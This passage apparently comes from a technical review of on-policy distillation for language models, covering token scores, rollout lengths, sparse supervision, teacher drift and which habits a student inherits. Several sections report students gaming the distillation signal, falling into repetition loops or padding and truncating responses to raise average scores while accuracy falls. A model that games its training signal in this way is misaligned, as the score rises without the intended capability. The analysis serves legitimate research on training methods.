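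The teachers' responses on these tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which gives a student's early mistakes little room to accumulate. The researchers therefore ran a further test on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models, where the teacher's responses averaged 622 tokens. On-policy training with reverse KL scored highest, at 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training. They describe the advantage as suggestive because they ran each setting only once and chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same test they reported. The result fits the theory that a student gains more from practising on its own mistakes as responses get longer. The study used students with at most 1.5 billion parameters and didn't test the much longer responses that Qwen3 and Thinking Machines trained on, where that benefit should be greatest.

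## How much of the token-by-token signal is useful

A rollout of 7,000 tokens gets 7,000 scores, but many of them may be redundant. If so, a developer could save much of the compute by using shorter rollouts.

Researchers have tested how much of the signal is useful by removing part of it and training on the rest. Most of their experiments drop positions, so the loss ignores some of the tokens in a rollout. One experiment keeps every position but drops some of the candidates, the possible next tokens the loss compares at each position. A student could need few positions but many candidates at each, or the reverse, so the two kinds of test should be interpreted separately.

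### Adding later tokens to the same rollouts

*Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, by Yao, Dou and Liu, measures the effect of applying the loss to more of each rollout. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The student wrote 64 rollouts for one mathematics problem of medium difficulty. The researchers then ran the training six times on this fixed text, with the loss covering the first 128, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens of each rollout. Each longer version included all the tokens in the shorter ones, so any difference between them could only come from the added tokens.

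Accuracy on competition problems improved only marginally beyond 1,024 tokens, although the last version covered up to seven times as many. The training loss fell quickly in all six runs, so slower training of the longer versions doesn't explain the small improvement.

Rollouts of 1,024 tokens may still be too short for ordinary training. The frozen test shows only that the rest of the same 64 rollouts adds little. Li and colleagues also trained the same student with the same teacher on fresh rollouts for thousands of problems. After 200 steps, limits of about 500 and 1,000 tokens had worked poorly, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 had worked best. Limits of 10,000 and 15,000 brought no further gain or made the student worse, which Li and colleagues link to unreliable scores late in a response.

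### What one block teaches about the others

Later tokens might add little because their scores are poor, or because the student has already learned the same thing from earlier tokens. To separate these explanations, Yao, Dou and Liu took the frozen rollouts with at least 4,096 tokens and divided the first 4,096 tokens of each into four equal blocks. They trained a fresh copy of the student on each block for 250 updates, keeping the text before the block as context but excluding it from the loss.

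They then measured disagreement in all four blocks as the average absolute token score. The table shows the percentage by which training reduced it.

| Block trained on | Tokens 1–1,024 | 1,025–2,048 | 2,049–3,072 | 3,073–4,096 | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 92.7 | 63.9 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 56.5 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 66.8 | 92.2 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| 2,049–3,072 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 92.0 | 65.8 | 55.4 |
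| 3,073–4,096 | 54.2 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 91.7 | 52.6 |

Training on any one block removed about 92% of the disagreement in that block, so the student could learn from late tokens as easily as from early ones. It also removed between 46.5% and 70.4% of the disagreement in blocks that the loss had ignored. The bottom row is the best evidence for redundancy, because training on the last block would not have halved the disagreement in the first if the last block's scores had been mostly noise.

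Accuracy was lowest after training on the last block, so late tokens may still be somewhat less useful. But the differences are small, and each figure comes from only four attempts per test problem.

All four blocks came from solutions to one problem, which could explain some of the transfer. A separate test used one rollout per problem, with many problems in the batch. The researchers divided these rollouts into 32 blocks of 128 tokens and computed the gradient each block would contribute to the first update. They compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity between blocks was 0.53 on mathematics and 0.68 on programming, and no pair fell below 0.17.

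If all 32 gradients had the same length and every pair had a similarity of 0.53, each would have a similarity of 0.74 to the average over all 4,096 tokens. A single block of 128 tokens would therefore push the student in much the same direction as the whole text.

The researchers also subtracted the average gradient from each block's gradient to isolate what was specific to that block, then checked whether this remainder was similar in two separate halves of the rollouts for one problem. The similarity was 0.79 for the first 128 tokens but averaged only 0.07 beyond 1,024 tokens, so late tokens push the student in directions that vary from rollout to rollout. They could still be useful, because at the same position one rollout may be looking for a method while another is already calculating, and the two need different corrections.

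The changes this student had to learn were probably unusually uniform. Its teacher differed from it only through reinforcement learning, which may have changed a few general tendencies that appear throughout a solution. Transfer could be weaker with a teacher that differs more, but nobody has run the block test with one.

### Random rollout lengths

Redundancy saves compute only if the student writes less. Yao, Dou and Liu therefore draw a random maximum length $H$ for each batch, from the multiples of 1,024 up to 7,168:

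$$P(H \ge 1024\,k) = k^{-\alpha}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 7.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every batch has the full limit, and a larger $\alpha$ makes short limits more common. With $\alpha = 1$, half of the batches limit each rollout to 1,024 tokens, and one in seven allows 7,168. All rollouts in a batch share one limit, so the hardware doesn't sit idle while a few long ones finish. The table shows the results on mathematics.

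| $\alpha$ | Average limit in tokens | Batches with the full limit | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,168 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 2,655 | 14% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 1,928 | 5% | 58.9% |
| 5 | 1,062 | 0.006% | 58.2% |

With $\alpha = 1$, each update took 45.5% of the usual time. The student got two more answers right out of 280, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement, so it is fairer to say that it did as well as before.

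Setting $\alpha = 5$ stopped almost every batch at 1,024 tokens, which led to 12 fewer correct answers. The sample is small, but the result agrees with what Li and colleagues found for very short limits.

The method gives early tokens more weight. If every rollout reaches its limit, $\alpha = 1$ gives the first 1,024 tokens 65% of the total weight and the last 1,024 tokens 2%, whereas full-length training gives each 1,024-token block 14%. Because the weights still add up to one, this distorts the overall gradient only to the extent that the gradient differs between blocks.

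Those parts were larger on programming, where a milder setting worked better. With $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy stayed competitive with full-length training, and each update took 60% as long. Yao, Dou and Liu think the gradients could plausibly explain the difference, but they measured the gradients only before training and so can't use them to predict the best $\alpha$.

### One or two tokens per rollout

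A much more drastic test comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*. The student wrote full rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens, but the loss used only one or two of them. The researchers chose these tokens in several ways:

- one token at random;
- the token with the lowest score, typically below −16, which means that the teacher found it less than a millionth as likely as the student did;
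- the token with the highest score, often above 3, which means that the teacher found it at least 20 times as likely;
- the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring token together.

For comparison, they also trained on a random 0.1% of tokens, which is three or four per rollout. They tested nine pairs of Qwen3 models on mathematics. The table shows accuracy for three of the pairs, averaged over three competitions and eight attempts per problem.

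| Tokens in the loss | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 4B student, 4B teacher | 8B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| All | 27.5 | 16.1 | 47.5 |
| One at random | 15.6 | 10.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.1% at random | 25.6 | 11.4 | 44.4 |
| Lowest score | 26.8 | 14.3 | 42.8 |
| Highest score | 29.0 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| Highest and lowest | 28.9 | 15.4 | 49.3 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 59.0 | 15.8 | 46.8 |

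Training on one random token per rollout gave the student 37 to 47% of the improvement it got from training on every token. Three or four random tokens per rollout gave about 90% in two of the pairs and 53% in the other.

Choosing the extreme scores worked better still, but this doesn't show that the student needs only one score. Finding the highest or lowest score requires comparing every score in the rollout, so the choice carries information from thousands of positions even though only one enters the loss. Random selection doesn't use that information, so it is the better measure of how much the student can learn from a few scores.

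Liu, Xu and colleagues report that at least one sparse version outperformed full training on seven of the nine pairs and matched it on the other two. However, they picked the best of six versions for each pair on the same test problems used for the comparison, so the winner would often come out slightly ahead by luck. A safer conclusion is that training on one or two well-chosen tokens worked about as well as training on all of them.

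More supervision did not always improve accuracy. When the researchers gradually removed the tokens with less extreme scores, accuracy often fell at first and then recovered once very few tokens remained.

Few of the chosen tokens seem to correct mistakes. In the first 20 steps of one run, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly correct words, numbers and symbols that the teacher would have written differently, and only a small fraction were mathematical errors. The highest-scoring tokens included digits, the openings of formulas, and words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore" that can change the direction of the reasoning.

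Some students also improved without becoming more like the teacher. When the 8-billion-parameter student trained on its highest-scoring tokens, its reverse KL rose from 0.27 to 1.12, while full training lowered it to 0.18. Both students ended with nearly the same accuracy. The loss on the highest-scoring tokens only raises the probability of tokens the teacher favours and never penalises the student for overusing them. This could explain the growing disagreement with the teacher, but not why the student still became better at mathematics.

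The results on programming were similar, though each test had only 50 problems. With Llama models, only two sparse versions generally did as well as full training. One used only the lowest-scoring token, and the other used the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.05% of scores in each rollout. The other sparse versions, including one that used a single random token, failed to improve the student. The researchers left out students from the Gemma and Mistral families because ordinary on-policy distillation failed to improve them. The result may therefore depend on the student already learning easily from its teacher.

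Sparse training also saves less than it seems to, because the student still writes complete rollouts, which use most of the compute. It reduces only the memory needed for the loss. Using random rollout lengths saves far more, even though it keeps many more tokens in the loss.

### Leaving out tokens that neither model expects

A large score doesn't always mean an important disagreement. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +2.3. The score is also +2.3 if the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, although the token is very unlikely under both models. *DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that such tokens can displace better ones.

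In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was distilled into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using only the 10% of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative. About a fifth of these tokens had a probability of at most 1% under both models, yet they made up half of the total absolute score. Replacing these low-probability tokens with those that had the next-largest scores raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 25.6% to 38.4%.

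Their selection rule therefore also takes into account how likely the token is. With $p$ for the student's probability, $q$ for the teacher's and $r$ for the token score, each token's priority is

$$s = |r|^{1-\beta}\,|q-p|^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the priority is the size of the score. At $\beta = 1$ it is the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.72 for the first token above and 0.0009 for the second. The method keeps the tokens with the highest priority in each rollout and trains on their ordinary scores. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked best.

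The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with the same 4-billion-parameter teacher. PowerOPD is an older method that keeps every token but limits extreme scores.

| Tokens in the loss | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| All, with limited scores (PowerOPD) | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| Random 40% | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| DIAL-OPD, 40% | 24.7 | 35.4 |
| Random 20% | 9.4 | 10.6 |
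| DIAL-OPD, 20% | 19.9 | 34.1 |

Keeping the right 40% of tokens beat using all of them by 5.3 points for the smaller student and 3.3 for the larger. But PowerOPD achieved most of that gain without dropping any tokens, so the improvement may come more from reducing the influence of misleading scores than from using fewer scores.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that a small student can't absorb so many signals and benefits from having fewer, even when they are dropped at random. In their first experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 38.4% on MATH-500 after training on a random 80% of tokens, against 30.2% with all of them. The main comparison doesn't support this claim, because training on a random 40% of tokens did worse than training on all of them, both on average and on MATH-500 (33.7% against 35.9%).

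Selecting tokens at random gave very different results in the two studies. Liu, Xu and colleagues kept most of the improvement with one token in a thousand, while Zhao and colleagues lost much of the final accuracy with one in five. The studies used different training problems and mostly different models. Zhao and colleagues also divided the loss by the number of selected tokens, while Liu, Xu and colleagues divided it by the full length of the response. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so we don't know how many random tokens are enough in general.

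### Keeping every position but fewer candidates

Li and colleagues kept every position in the loss but removed some of the candidate tokens at each one. They used top-k scoring with the 16 most likely tokens, on the same DeepSeek student and teacher as in the block test, and compared three versions of the loss. The first covered the student's top 16 tokens, the second only the tokens in both models' top 16, and the third only the tokens in one model's top 16 but not the other's.

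Training on the shared candidates matched training on the student's full list on all three benchmarks, while training on the unshared ones was consistently worse. When the student trained on either the shared candidates or the full list, the overlap ratio (the share of the student's top 16 candidates that are also in the teacher's top 16) rose from about 72% to more than 91%.

The overlap was 72% at the start, so the shared list had 11 or 12 tokens on average. Those tokens held 97 to 99% of the probability in both models. Reverse KL gives very little weight to tokens that are very unlikely under the student, so the other candidates could hardly have affected training. The result mainly confirms that this loss works by shifting probability among tokens that are already likely under both models.

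The shared list could leave out the tokens a student needs to learn when the teacher has information the student lacks. In the earlier example of recently released software functions, the correct name often had a probability of at most 0.001 under the student. If it wasn't among the student's 16 most likely tokens, this loss would never directly raise its probability.

### Where the two models disagree most

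In the frying-pan example, the largest penalties fell on the words that started the mistake. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* tests how often this happens in computer programs. Its teacher was the student itself, given feedback that it didn't have when it wrote the program. For each program, the researchers found the position where the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities differed most.

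In 45 to 71% of cases, that position was in a comment, a documentation string or other text unrelated to the program's logic. The researchers judged the token there to be the primary cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

These positions could still affect the outcome. When the teacher wrote the rest of the program from that point, it produced a correct solution 13.3% of the time. When the researchers changed only that token to the teacher's choice and let the student continue, the student succeeded 9.9% of the time. A comment can describe the method that the next lines will use, so changing its first word may lead to a different program. Crediting the changed token with all of these successes would require knowing how often the student succeeds when it tries again from the same place without the change.

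The researchers suggest that this training works more by steering what the student writes next than by correcting mistakes. That fits the "But" and "Wait" tokens that Liu, Xu and colleagues found with a separate teacher. The percentages may not carry over to separate teachers, though, because a model that has read the feedback differs from the student only through that feedback, and its low success rate shows that it often couldn't use the feedback.

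### What this does to the count of bits

In the argument from bits, the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of tokens, $N$. The block test suggests that the student learns far less than this amount, because the scores in one block already contain much of the useful information in the others.

Token scores that push the model in the same direction are still useful together, because each one is a noisy estimate, as the three-token example showed, and averaging them reduces the noise. This would explain why training on three or four random tokens per rollout worked so much better than training on one, and why adding thousands more helped so little. A long rollout is therefore more useful than a single score, but much less useful than $N$ scores that each carry different information.

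When the loss used only one random token per rollout, the student still made more than a third of the usual progress. This result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the student received one number per response, as it does from an outcome reward. A token score can take many values, so it may carry more than one bit, but its information no longer grows with the length of the response. The benefit of distillation must therefore come partly from what each score measures, which is agreement with the teacher at one particular token. In preliminary runs, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, did not improve the student when the loss used so few tokens.

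Counting bits also includes parts of the teacher's probabilities that aren't worth learning. The 8-billion-parameter student, for example, became more accurate while moving away from its teacher, and some scores concern comments or a different choice of words. The number of scored tokens is therefore a poor guide to how fast a student will improve. A developer would learn more from a short trial at two or three rollout lengths.

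## When the teacher's scores mislead the student

Training on some token scores makes the student worse. This seems to conflict with Thinking Machines' claim that reverse KL is "unhackable", unlike most reward models. A language model hacks a reward model when it exploits the reward model's quirks to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

### What the claim gets right

On-policy distillation scores the student directly against the teacher, so the student has no learned approximation of the teacher to exploit. If the reverse KL is zero at every prefix the student can reach, the student behaves exactly as the teacher does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, calls reverse KL "non-gameable relative to a fixed teacher, not unhackable". The student still inherits the teacher's faults, including bad habits and any damage from quantization,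 which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

The guarantee also covers only the end point of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that a student can get worse as it moves toward a better teacher. Its example has three possible responses with different rewards. The last column shows the student after one update with a step size of 0.1.

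| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 |
| Useless | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 |

The teacher is better on average than the student because it gives the good response more often, although it also gives the useless one more often. Reverse KL quickly lowers the student's probability of giving the mediocre response. Most of that probability moves to the useless response, because the student rarely writes the good one and reverse KL raises the probability of rare responses slowly. With enough further training, the student would still reach the teacher's average of 0.325.

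A second gap matters more in practice. Developers usually watch the average disagreement per token, but the student's own writing determines which prefixes enter that average. Suppose the reverse KL averages 0.3 over the first 100 tokens of a response and 0.0004 over the next 7,900. The average for the whole response is 0.004, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though disagreement in the opening hasn't fallen. The average can therefore improve because the student writes a larger share of its tokens where the two models agree.

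### Scoring text the teacher would not have written

As a response gets longer, the student's small departures from what the teacher would write add up, so the teacher scores less and less familiar text. DAgger's guarantee requires an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes, which the teacher may not be able to do once the text has drifted this way.

To test how well a teacher recovers from a student's partial solution, Li and colleagues generated student rollouts for 2,000 mathematics prompts, kept those longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher write the rest. After 1,000 student tokens, the teacher's continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. However, rollouts this long probably come mostly from problems where the student is stuck, and by then it may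 have settled on a wrong answer. The test shows that the teacher can rarely bring a long rollout to a correct answer, but it doesn't directly show that the teacher's scores there are wrong.

The training runs give more direct evidence of harm. With a limit of 15,000 tokens, the student's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) rose first at the end of its responses, then at earlier positions as training continued. The teacher's entropy showed a similar pattern, and the overlap ratio dropped sharply. Runs with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens stayed stable. A shorter limit is therefore the simplest remedy, and the student loses little when late tokens mostly repeat what it has learned from early ones.

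In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the problem supervision fidelity decay. They had a 32-billion-parameter teacher continue competition solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter student had begun. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher solved fewer problems and gave a lower probability to the next token it ranked most likely. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Ordinary distillation made the problem slightly worse, moving the midpoint of the decline from about 7,430 student tokens to 7,040.

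An unsure teacher gives many tokens similar log-probabilities, so the differences between token scores come mostly from the student. Such scores weaken the student's existing preferences, although Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that they reinforce them. Suppose the teacher gives each of three tokens a probability of one third, while the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the student's log-probability from the teacher's gives a score of −0.88 for the student's most likely token and +1.20 for each of the other two, so the update makes the student's probabilities more even. This fits the rising entropy that Li and colleagues observed.

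The remedy that Liu, Lou and colleagues propose, Lookahead Group Reward, uses the teacher's confidence one token later:

1. At positions where the student is uncertain, which settle at about a tenth of the total, the method takes the student's eight most likely tokens.
2. For each candidate, it finds the highest probability that the teacher would give to any token coming next.
3. It subtracts the average of the eight values and divides by their standard deviation, which leaves a ranking of the candidates.
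4. It adds this reward to the usual training signal, so that the student favours tokens after which the teacher can still give clear guidance.

The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter student did with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, as the average percentage of problems solved on three years of AIME.

| Maximum response length | Ordinary distillation | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
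| 9,000 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| 16,000 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| 39,000 | 35.1 | 39.3 |

Lookahead helped most at the longest token limit, as the theory predicts, and hurt at the shortest. But ordinary distillation lost only about 2 points between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, so drift did only modest damage for this pair.

The student can also hack the remedy, a lookahead reward. When the researchers gave this reward ten times its normal weight, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 37.1%. The student had started to repeat itself, because repetition makes the teacher's next-token predictions very confident.

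### Loops that the teacher continues

Ordinary distillation can produce the same repetition without any reward for confidence. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of rollouts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. One rollout repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In another, the student repeated a stock sentence about being a helpful assistant until it and the teacher always agreed on the most likely next token and the median KL divergence between them fell to 0.0004.

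To isolate the effect of repetition, Yu and colleagues built prefixes with different numbers of cycles and compared the models on the same tokens afterwards. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence 63-fold. They then cut off real rollouts 200 tokens after a loop had begun and had the teacher write 256 more tokens, always choosing the most likely one. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases, meaning that at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in its text had already appeared in the last 256 tokens of the prefix. A teacher that sampled its tokens might leave the loop more often, since one unlikely token can break a cycle. But the token scores come from the same probabilities, which strongly favour another repetition.

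A teacher can give loops high scores even if it never loops in its own responses. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher hit the length limit in 2.1% of its own responses and never repeated itself severely. After distillation, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% repeated severely, although accuracy still rose by 5.2 points. The teacher would almost never start a loop, but once the student has started one, the teacher assigns a high probability to each further token. This contradicts the claim that reverse KL is unhackable, because a response can score well token by token and still be one the teacher would be very unlikely to write.

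Scores near zero explain why loops survive training but not why they become more common. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The trouble can begin where the teacher gives almost all its probability to one essential token, such as part of the required format, that the student almost never writes. Training lowers the probability of the student's usual token, but the probability of the teacher's token stays near zero, so other tokens become more likely instead. Responses then grow longer and fewer finish within the length limit. The teacher also looped more often when it continued student text from near or after the first repetition, so by then it could no longer correct the student.

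Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called TIDE, which skips positions where the models roughly agree. It applies two corrections, each to the fifth of positions with the worst mismatch of the relevant kind:

- If the student writes a token that the teacher considers much less likely, TIDE replaces the token score $r$ with $2(e^{r/2}-1)$. The result is close to $r$ for small disagreements and never falls below −2, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the update.
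- If the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely choices, TIDE directly raises the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. It doesn't have to wait for the student to sample them.

The table gives averages over nine mathematics benchmarks for the same two models. The teacher itself solved 36.6%.

| Training | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | Responses without a final answer |
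|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,465 | 57% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 | 66% |
| GRPO | 16.3% | 5,261 | 17% |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 | 5% |

The untrained student already failed to give a final answer more than half the time, so distillation worsened an existing fault. Removing the loops doesn't account for most of TIDE's gain. When the researchers reduced the second correction to a quarter of its normal weight, the student still solved 20.1% of the problems, although its responses averaged 26,900 tokens and 42% had no final answer. Many of the loops may therefore occur on problems the student would have got wrong anyway.

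The problem depends heavily on the pair of models. When the student and teacher were similar from the start, ordinary distillation shortened the student's responses from about 12,500 tokens to 7,700, and TIDE improved accuracy by only 1 point.

### Average scores and response length

Gu and colleagues found that summing token scores favours short responses, because the scores are negative on average. Averaging the scores over a response creates different shortcuts, which *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls length exploitation.

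A student rewarded for its average score per token can raise that average by padding. Suppose a wrong solution has 400 tokens and a total score of −40, for an average of −0.1. Adding 3,600 filler tokens that score about zero raises the average to about −0.01. The student can also raise its average by stopping early. A response might open by restating the problem in 20 tokens to which the teacher gives an average score of +0.02. If the student ends the response there, it keeps that average and avoids the negative scores that a real attempt would bring.

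Wang and colleagues saw both patterns. In one run, the responses of a 1.7-billion-parameter student grew much longer, and many hit the length limit before giving an answer. In another run, with a teacher of the same size as the student, the student eventually wrote only very short responses. The average score rose in both runs while accuracy fell.

This shows that the average score is a poor measure of progress, but it doesn't fully explain the student's behaviour. The loss in these runs scores each token separately, so it doesn't credit a token for making the response longer or shorter. Dividing by the response's length would weaken the penalty on a padded wrong answer, but that isn't the same as rewarding the padding. The loops described above could produce the same rise in length.

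*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces growing response length to a more direct cause. The student and teacher may use different special tokens to end a response. The teacher then gives the student's token a low probability even where the teacher would also stop, so the student gets a large penalty for stopping and learns to continue. Changing the sampling software to accept either token isn't enough, because the teacher's scores stay the same. Aligning the two models' probabilities of stopping, whichever token each one uses, consistently reduced the problem.

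Wang and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. Hard clipping replaces any score beyond a fixed bound with the bound itself, while log compression replaces $r$ with $\mathrm{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns −16 into −2.8 but barely changes −0.1. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter base student, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Both teachers had been trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

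| Teacher | Ordinary scores | Clipped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4B | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Clipping also shortened the responses with the larger teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest it worked better there because a very different teacher's extreme scores are mostly noise, which compression shrinks but doesn't remove. The gains are small, though, and neither method changes how an average depends on length. Even with ordinary scores, both students ended far above their starting average of 4.5. The same-sized teacher's student later collapsed into very short responses, so stopping training before then would presumably have preserved most of the benefit.

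### Whether correct answers get higher scores

An incorrect response can score well because it is predictable, but correct responses could still score higher overall. Li and colleagues checked this using two teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was the student itself after further reinforcement learning, and distilling from it worked. The other had 7 billion parameters and slightly better benchmark results, but distilling from it did not improve the student.

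The researchers averaged the token scores in each rollout and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random correct rollout has a higher average than a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.73 for the teacher that helped and 0.75 for the one that failed. These figures may overstate how well either teacher recognises a correct solution. If they pooled rollouts from many problems, as they seem to have done, correct rollouts would come mostly from easy problems, where the teacher and student are both confident and so tend to agree.

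The correlation, whatever its value, wasn't enough to make the second teacher useful. Training adjusts individual tokens and never compares whole rollouts. Li and colleagues suggest that the failing teacher's scores push the student in different directions at different positions and partly cancel out. Late in training, the student disagreed more with this teacher than with the helpful one on the likely tokens that student and teacher shared, yet the gradients were smaller. The researchers didn't measure the directions, so this explanation is untested. The failing run also began with a much smaller loss, so the teacher may have disagreed with the student too little to teach it much.

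Wang and colleagues use a related measure, which they call informativeness:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}[\,\bar r \mid \text{correct}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\bar r \mid \text{incorrect}\,],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average token score of a rollout. A negative value means that incorrect rollouts get better scores. They tracked it while distilling four teachers into the same base student, with clipped scores:

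- For two released Qwen3 models, informativeness stayed near zero. The students improved quickly on easier problems and then stalled on harder ones.
- For the 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO, it stayed negative. This was the strongest of the four models, but Wang and colleagues describe it as the least effective teacher.
- For the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO, it started negative and later became positive. This teacher produced the best student.

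The contrast between the last two teachers is less clear than it sounds. Wang and colleagues write that the larger teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, but their final results give it 13.5% with clipped scores, against 13.7% for the smaller teacher's student. Loops could also make informativeness negative even if the teacher judges reasoning well, because a long loop brings a wrong rollout's average score close to zero. A developer who measured informativeness before training would have rejected the best teacher, because its informativeness was negative at first.

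*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tests more directly whether the teacher has to be right, by selecting training problems according to whether the teacher can solve them. A teacher given additional reinforcement learning still improved the student when it could solve none of the training problems. A teacher trained by the same recipe as the student remained ineffective even when it could solve all of them. Restricting the prompts to problems the teacher can solve is therefore unlikely to fix a failing run.

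## Which of the teacher's habits the student takes over

A teacher's next-token probabilities reflect how it writes, including its methods, phrasing, language and how long it reasons before answering. The loss doesn't separate these, so a student could take over any of them. Li and colleagues call a model's typical way of reasoning its thinking pattern and compare two models' patterns using the overlap ratio. Their experiments suggest that the teacher's thinking pattern affects the student more than the teacher's accuracy does.

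### Distilling a model back towards its earlier self

Several experiments described above trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to match a version of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with the reinforcement-trained version as the student and the earlier version, which was much weaker at competition mathematics, as the teacher. Distillation removed almost exactly the gains that reinforcement learning had brought.

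The loss trains the student to match its teacher, which it can do because the two models are the same size and one was derived from the other. A student that matches a weak teacher solves only as many problems as the teacher does.

In the second run, Li and colleagues replaced the teacher with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family, which scored slightly higher than the student. Surprisingly, the student's accuracy still fell, along nearly the same curve as in the first run and to about the same level.

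Even a more accurate teacher can push the student back to its old methods, because it only scores the student's text and never solves a problem itself. Suppose reinforcement learning had raised the student's probability of starting with a certain method from 0.3 to 0.8, while both DeepSeek teachers still assign that method 0.3. Either teacher then gives it a token score of ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ −0.98, which trains the student to use it less. The larger teacher may carry out the old methods more reliably, but the student still has to carry them out with 1.5 billion parameters.

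Li and colleagues conclude that the two teachers give nearly identical probabilities on the student's text. They attribute the larger model's higher score to a closer fit to the same training data rather than a new way of reasoning. But they infer the similarity in probabilities from the students' results, which could be similar even if the teachers' probabilities differed. The 7-billion-parameter model may reason in new ways that a small student can't copy. Either way, the teacher's benchmark score was a poor guide to what the student would learn.

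### Closer teachers and newly trained skills

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison in the usual direction, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of two teachers with 4 billion parameters and broadly similar accuracy. One teacher was the released Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The other was Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO, which did slightly worse on the benchmarks but had a higher overlap ratio with the student at the start. The GRPO teacher produced the better student. The overlap ratios of the two runs converged later in training, but the accuracy gap remained, so Li and colleagues suggest that later training can't make up for an early mismatch.

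The GRPO teacher had a second advantage, though, because it had trained on the same problems that Li and colleagues used for distillation. When they later kept this teacher and student and changed only the problems, the student did better with the teacher's training problems than with the same number of other mathematics problems. The first comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from a similar thinking pattern.

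The later test also shows a weakness of the overlap ratio. The student did better on the teacher's own problems, even though the ratio was lower throughout. The two models shared fewer of their top tokens, but the student put more of its probability on the ones they shared. A developer who relied on the overlap ratio alone would have chosen the worse set of problems.

Li and colleagues kept the problems the same but changed the wording of the instructions to match the format used in a teacher's reinforcement learning. The overlap ratio and the student's accuracy both rose.

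Similarity isn't enough if the teacher has nothing new to offer. Li and colleagues tested this with two pairs of teachers, one from the DeepSeek family and one from Qwen3. In each pair, the second teacher was the first after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. A stronger teacher gives the student more room to improve, so they also measured how much of the gap the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovery} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}.$$

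For example, a student that rises from 30% to 46% with a teacher at 50% recovers 80% of the gap. In both families, students improved much more and recovered more of the gap when the teacher had further reinforcement learning. The students therefore took over more of what a teacher had gained from reinforcement learning than of what it had gained from being larger. This agrees with the compute comparisons by Liu, Li and colleagues, where a GRPO-trained copy of the student was a far more efficient teacher than a released model.

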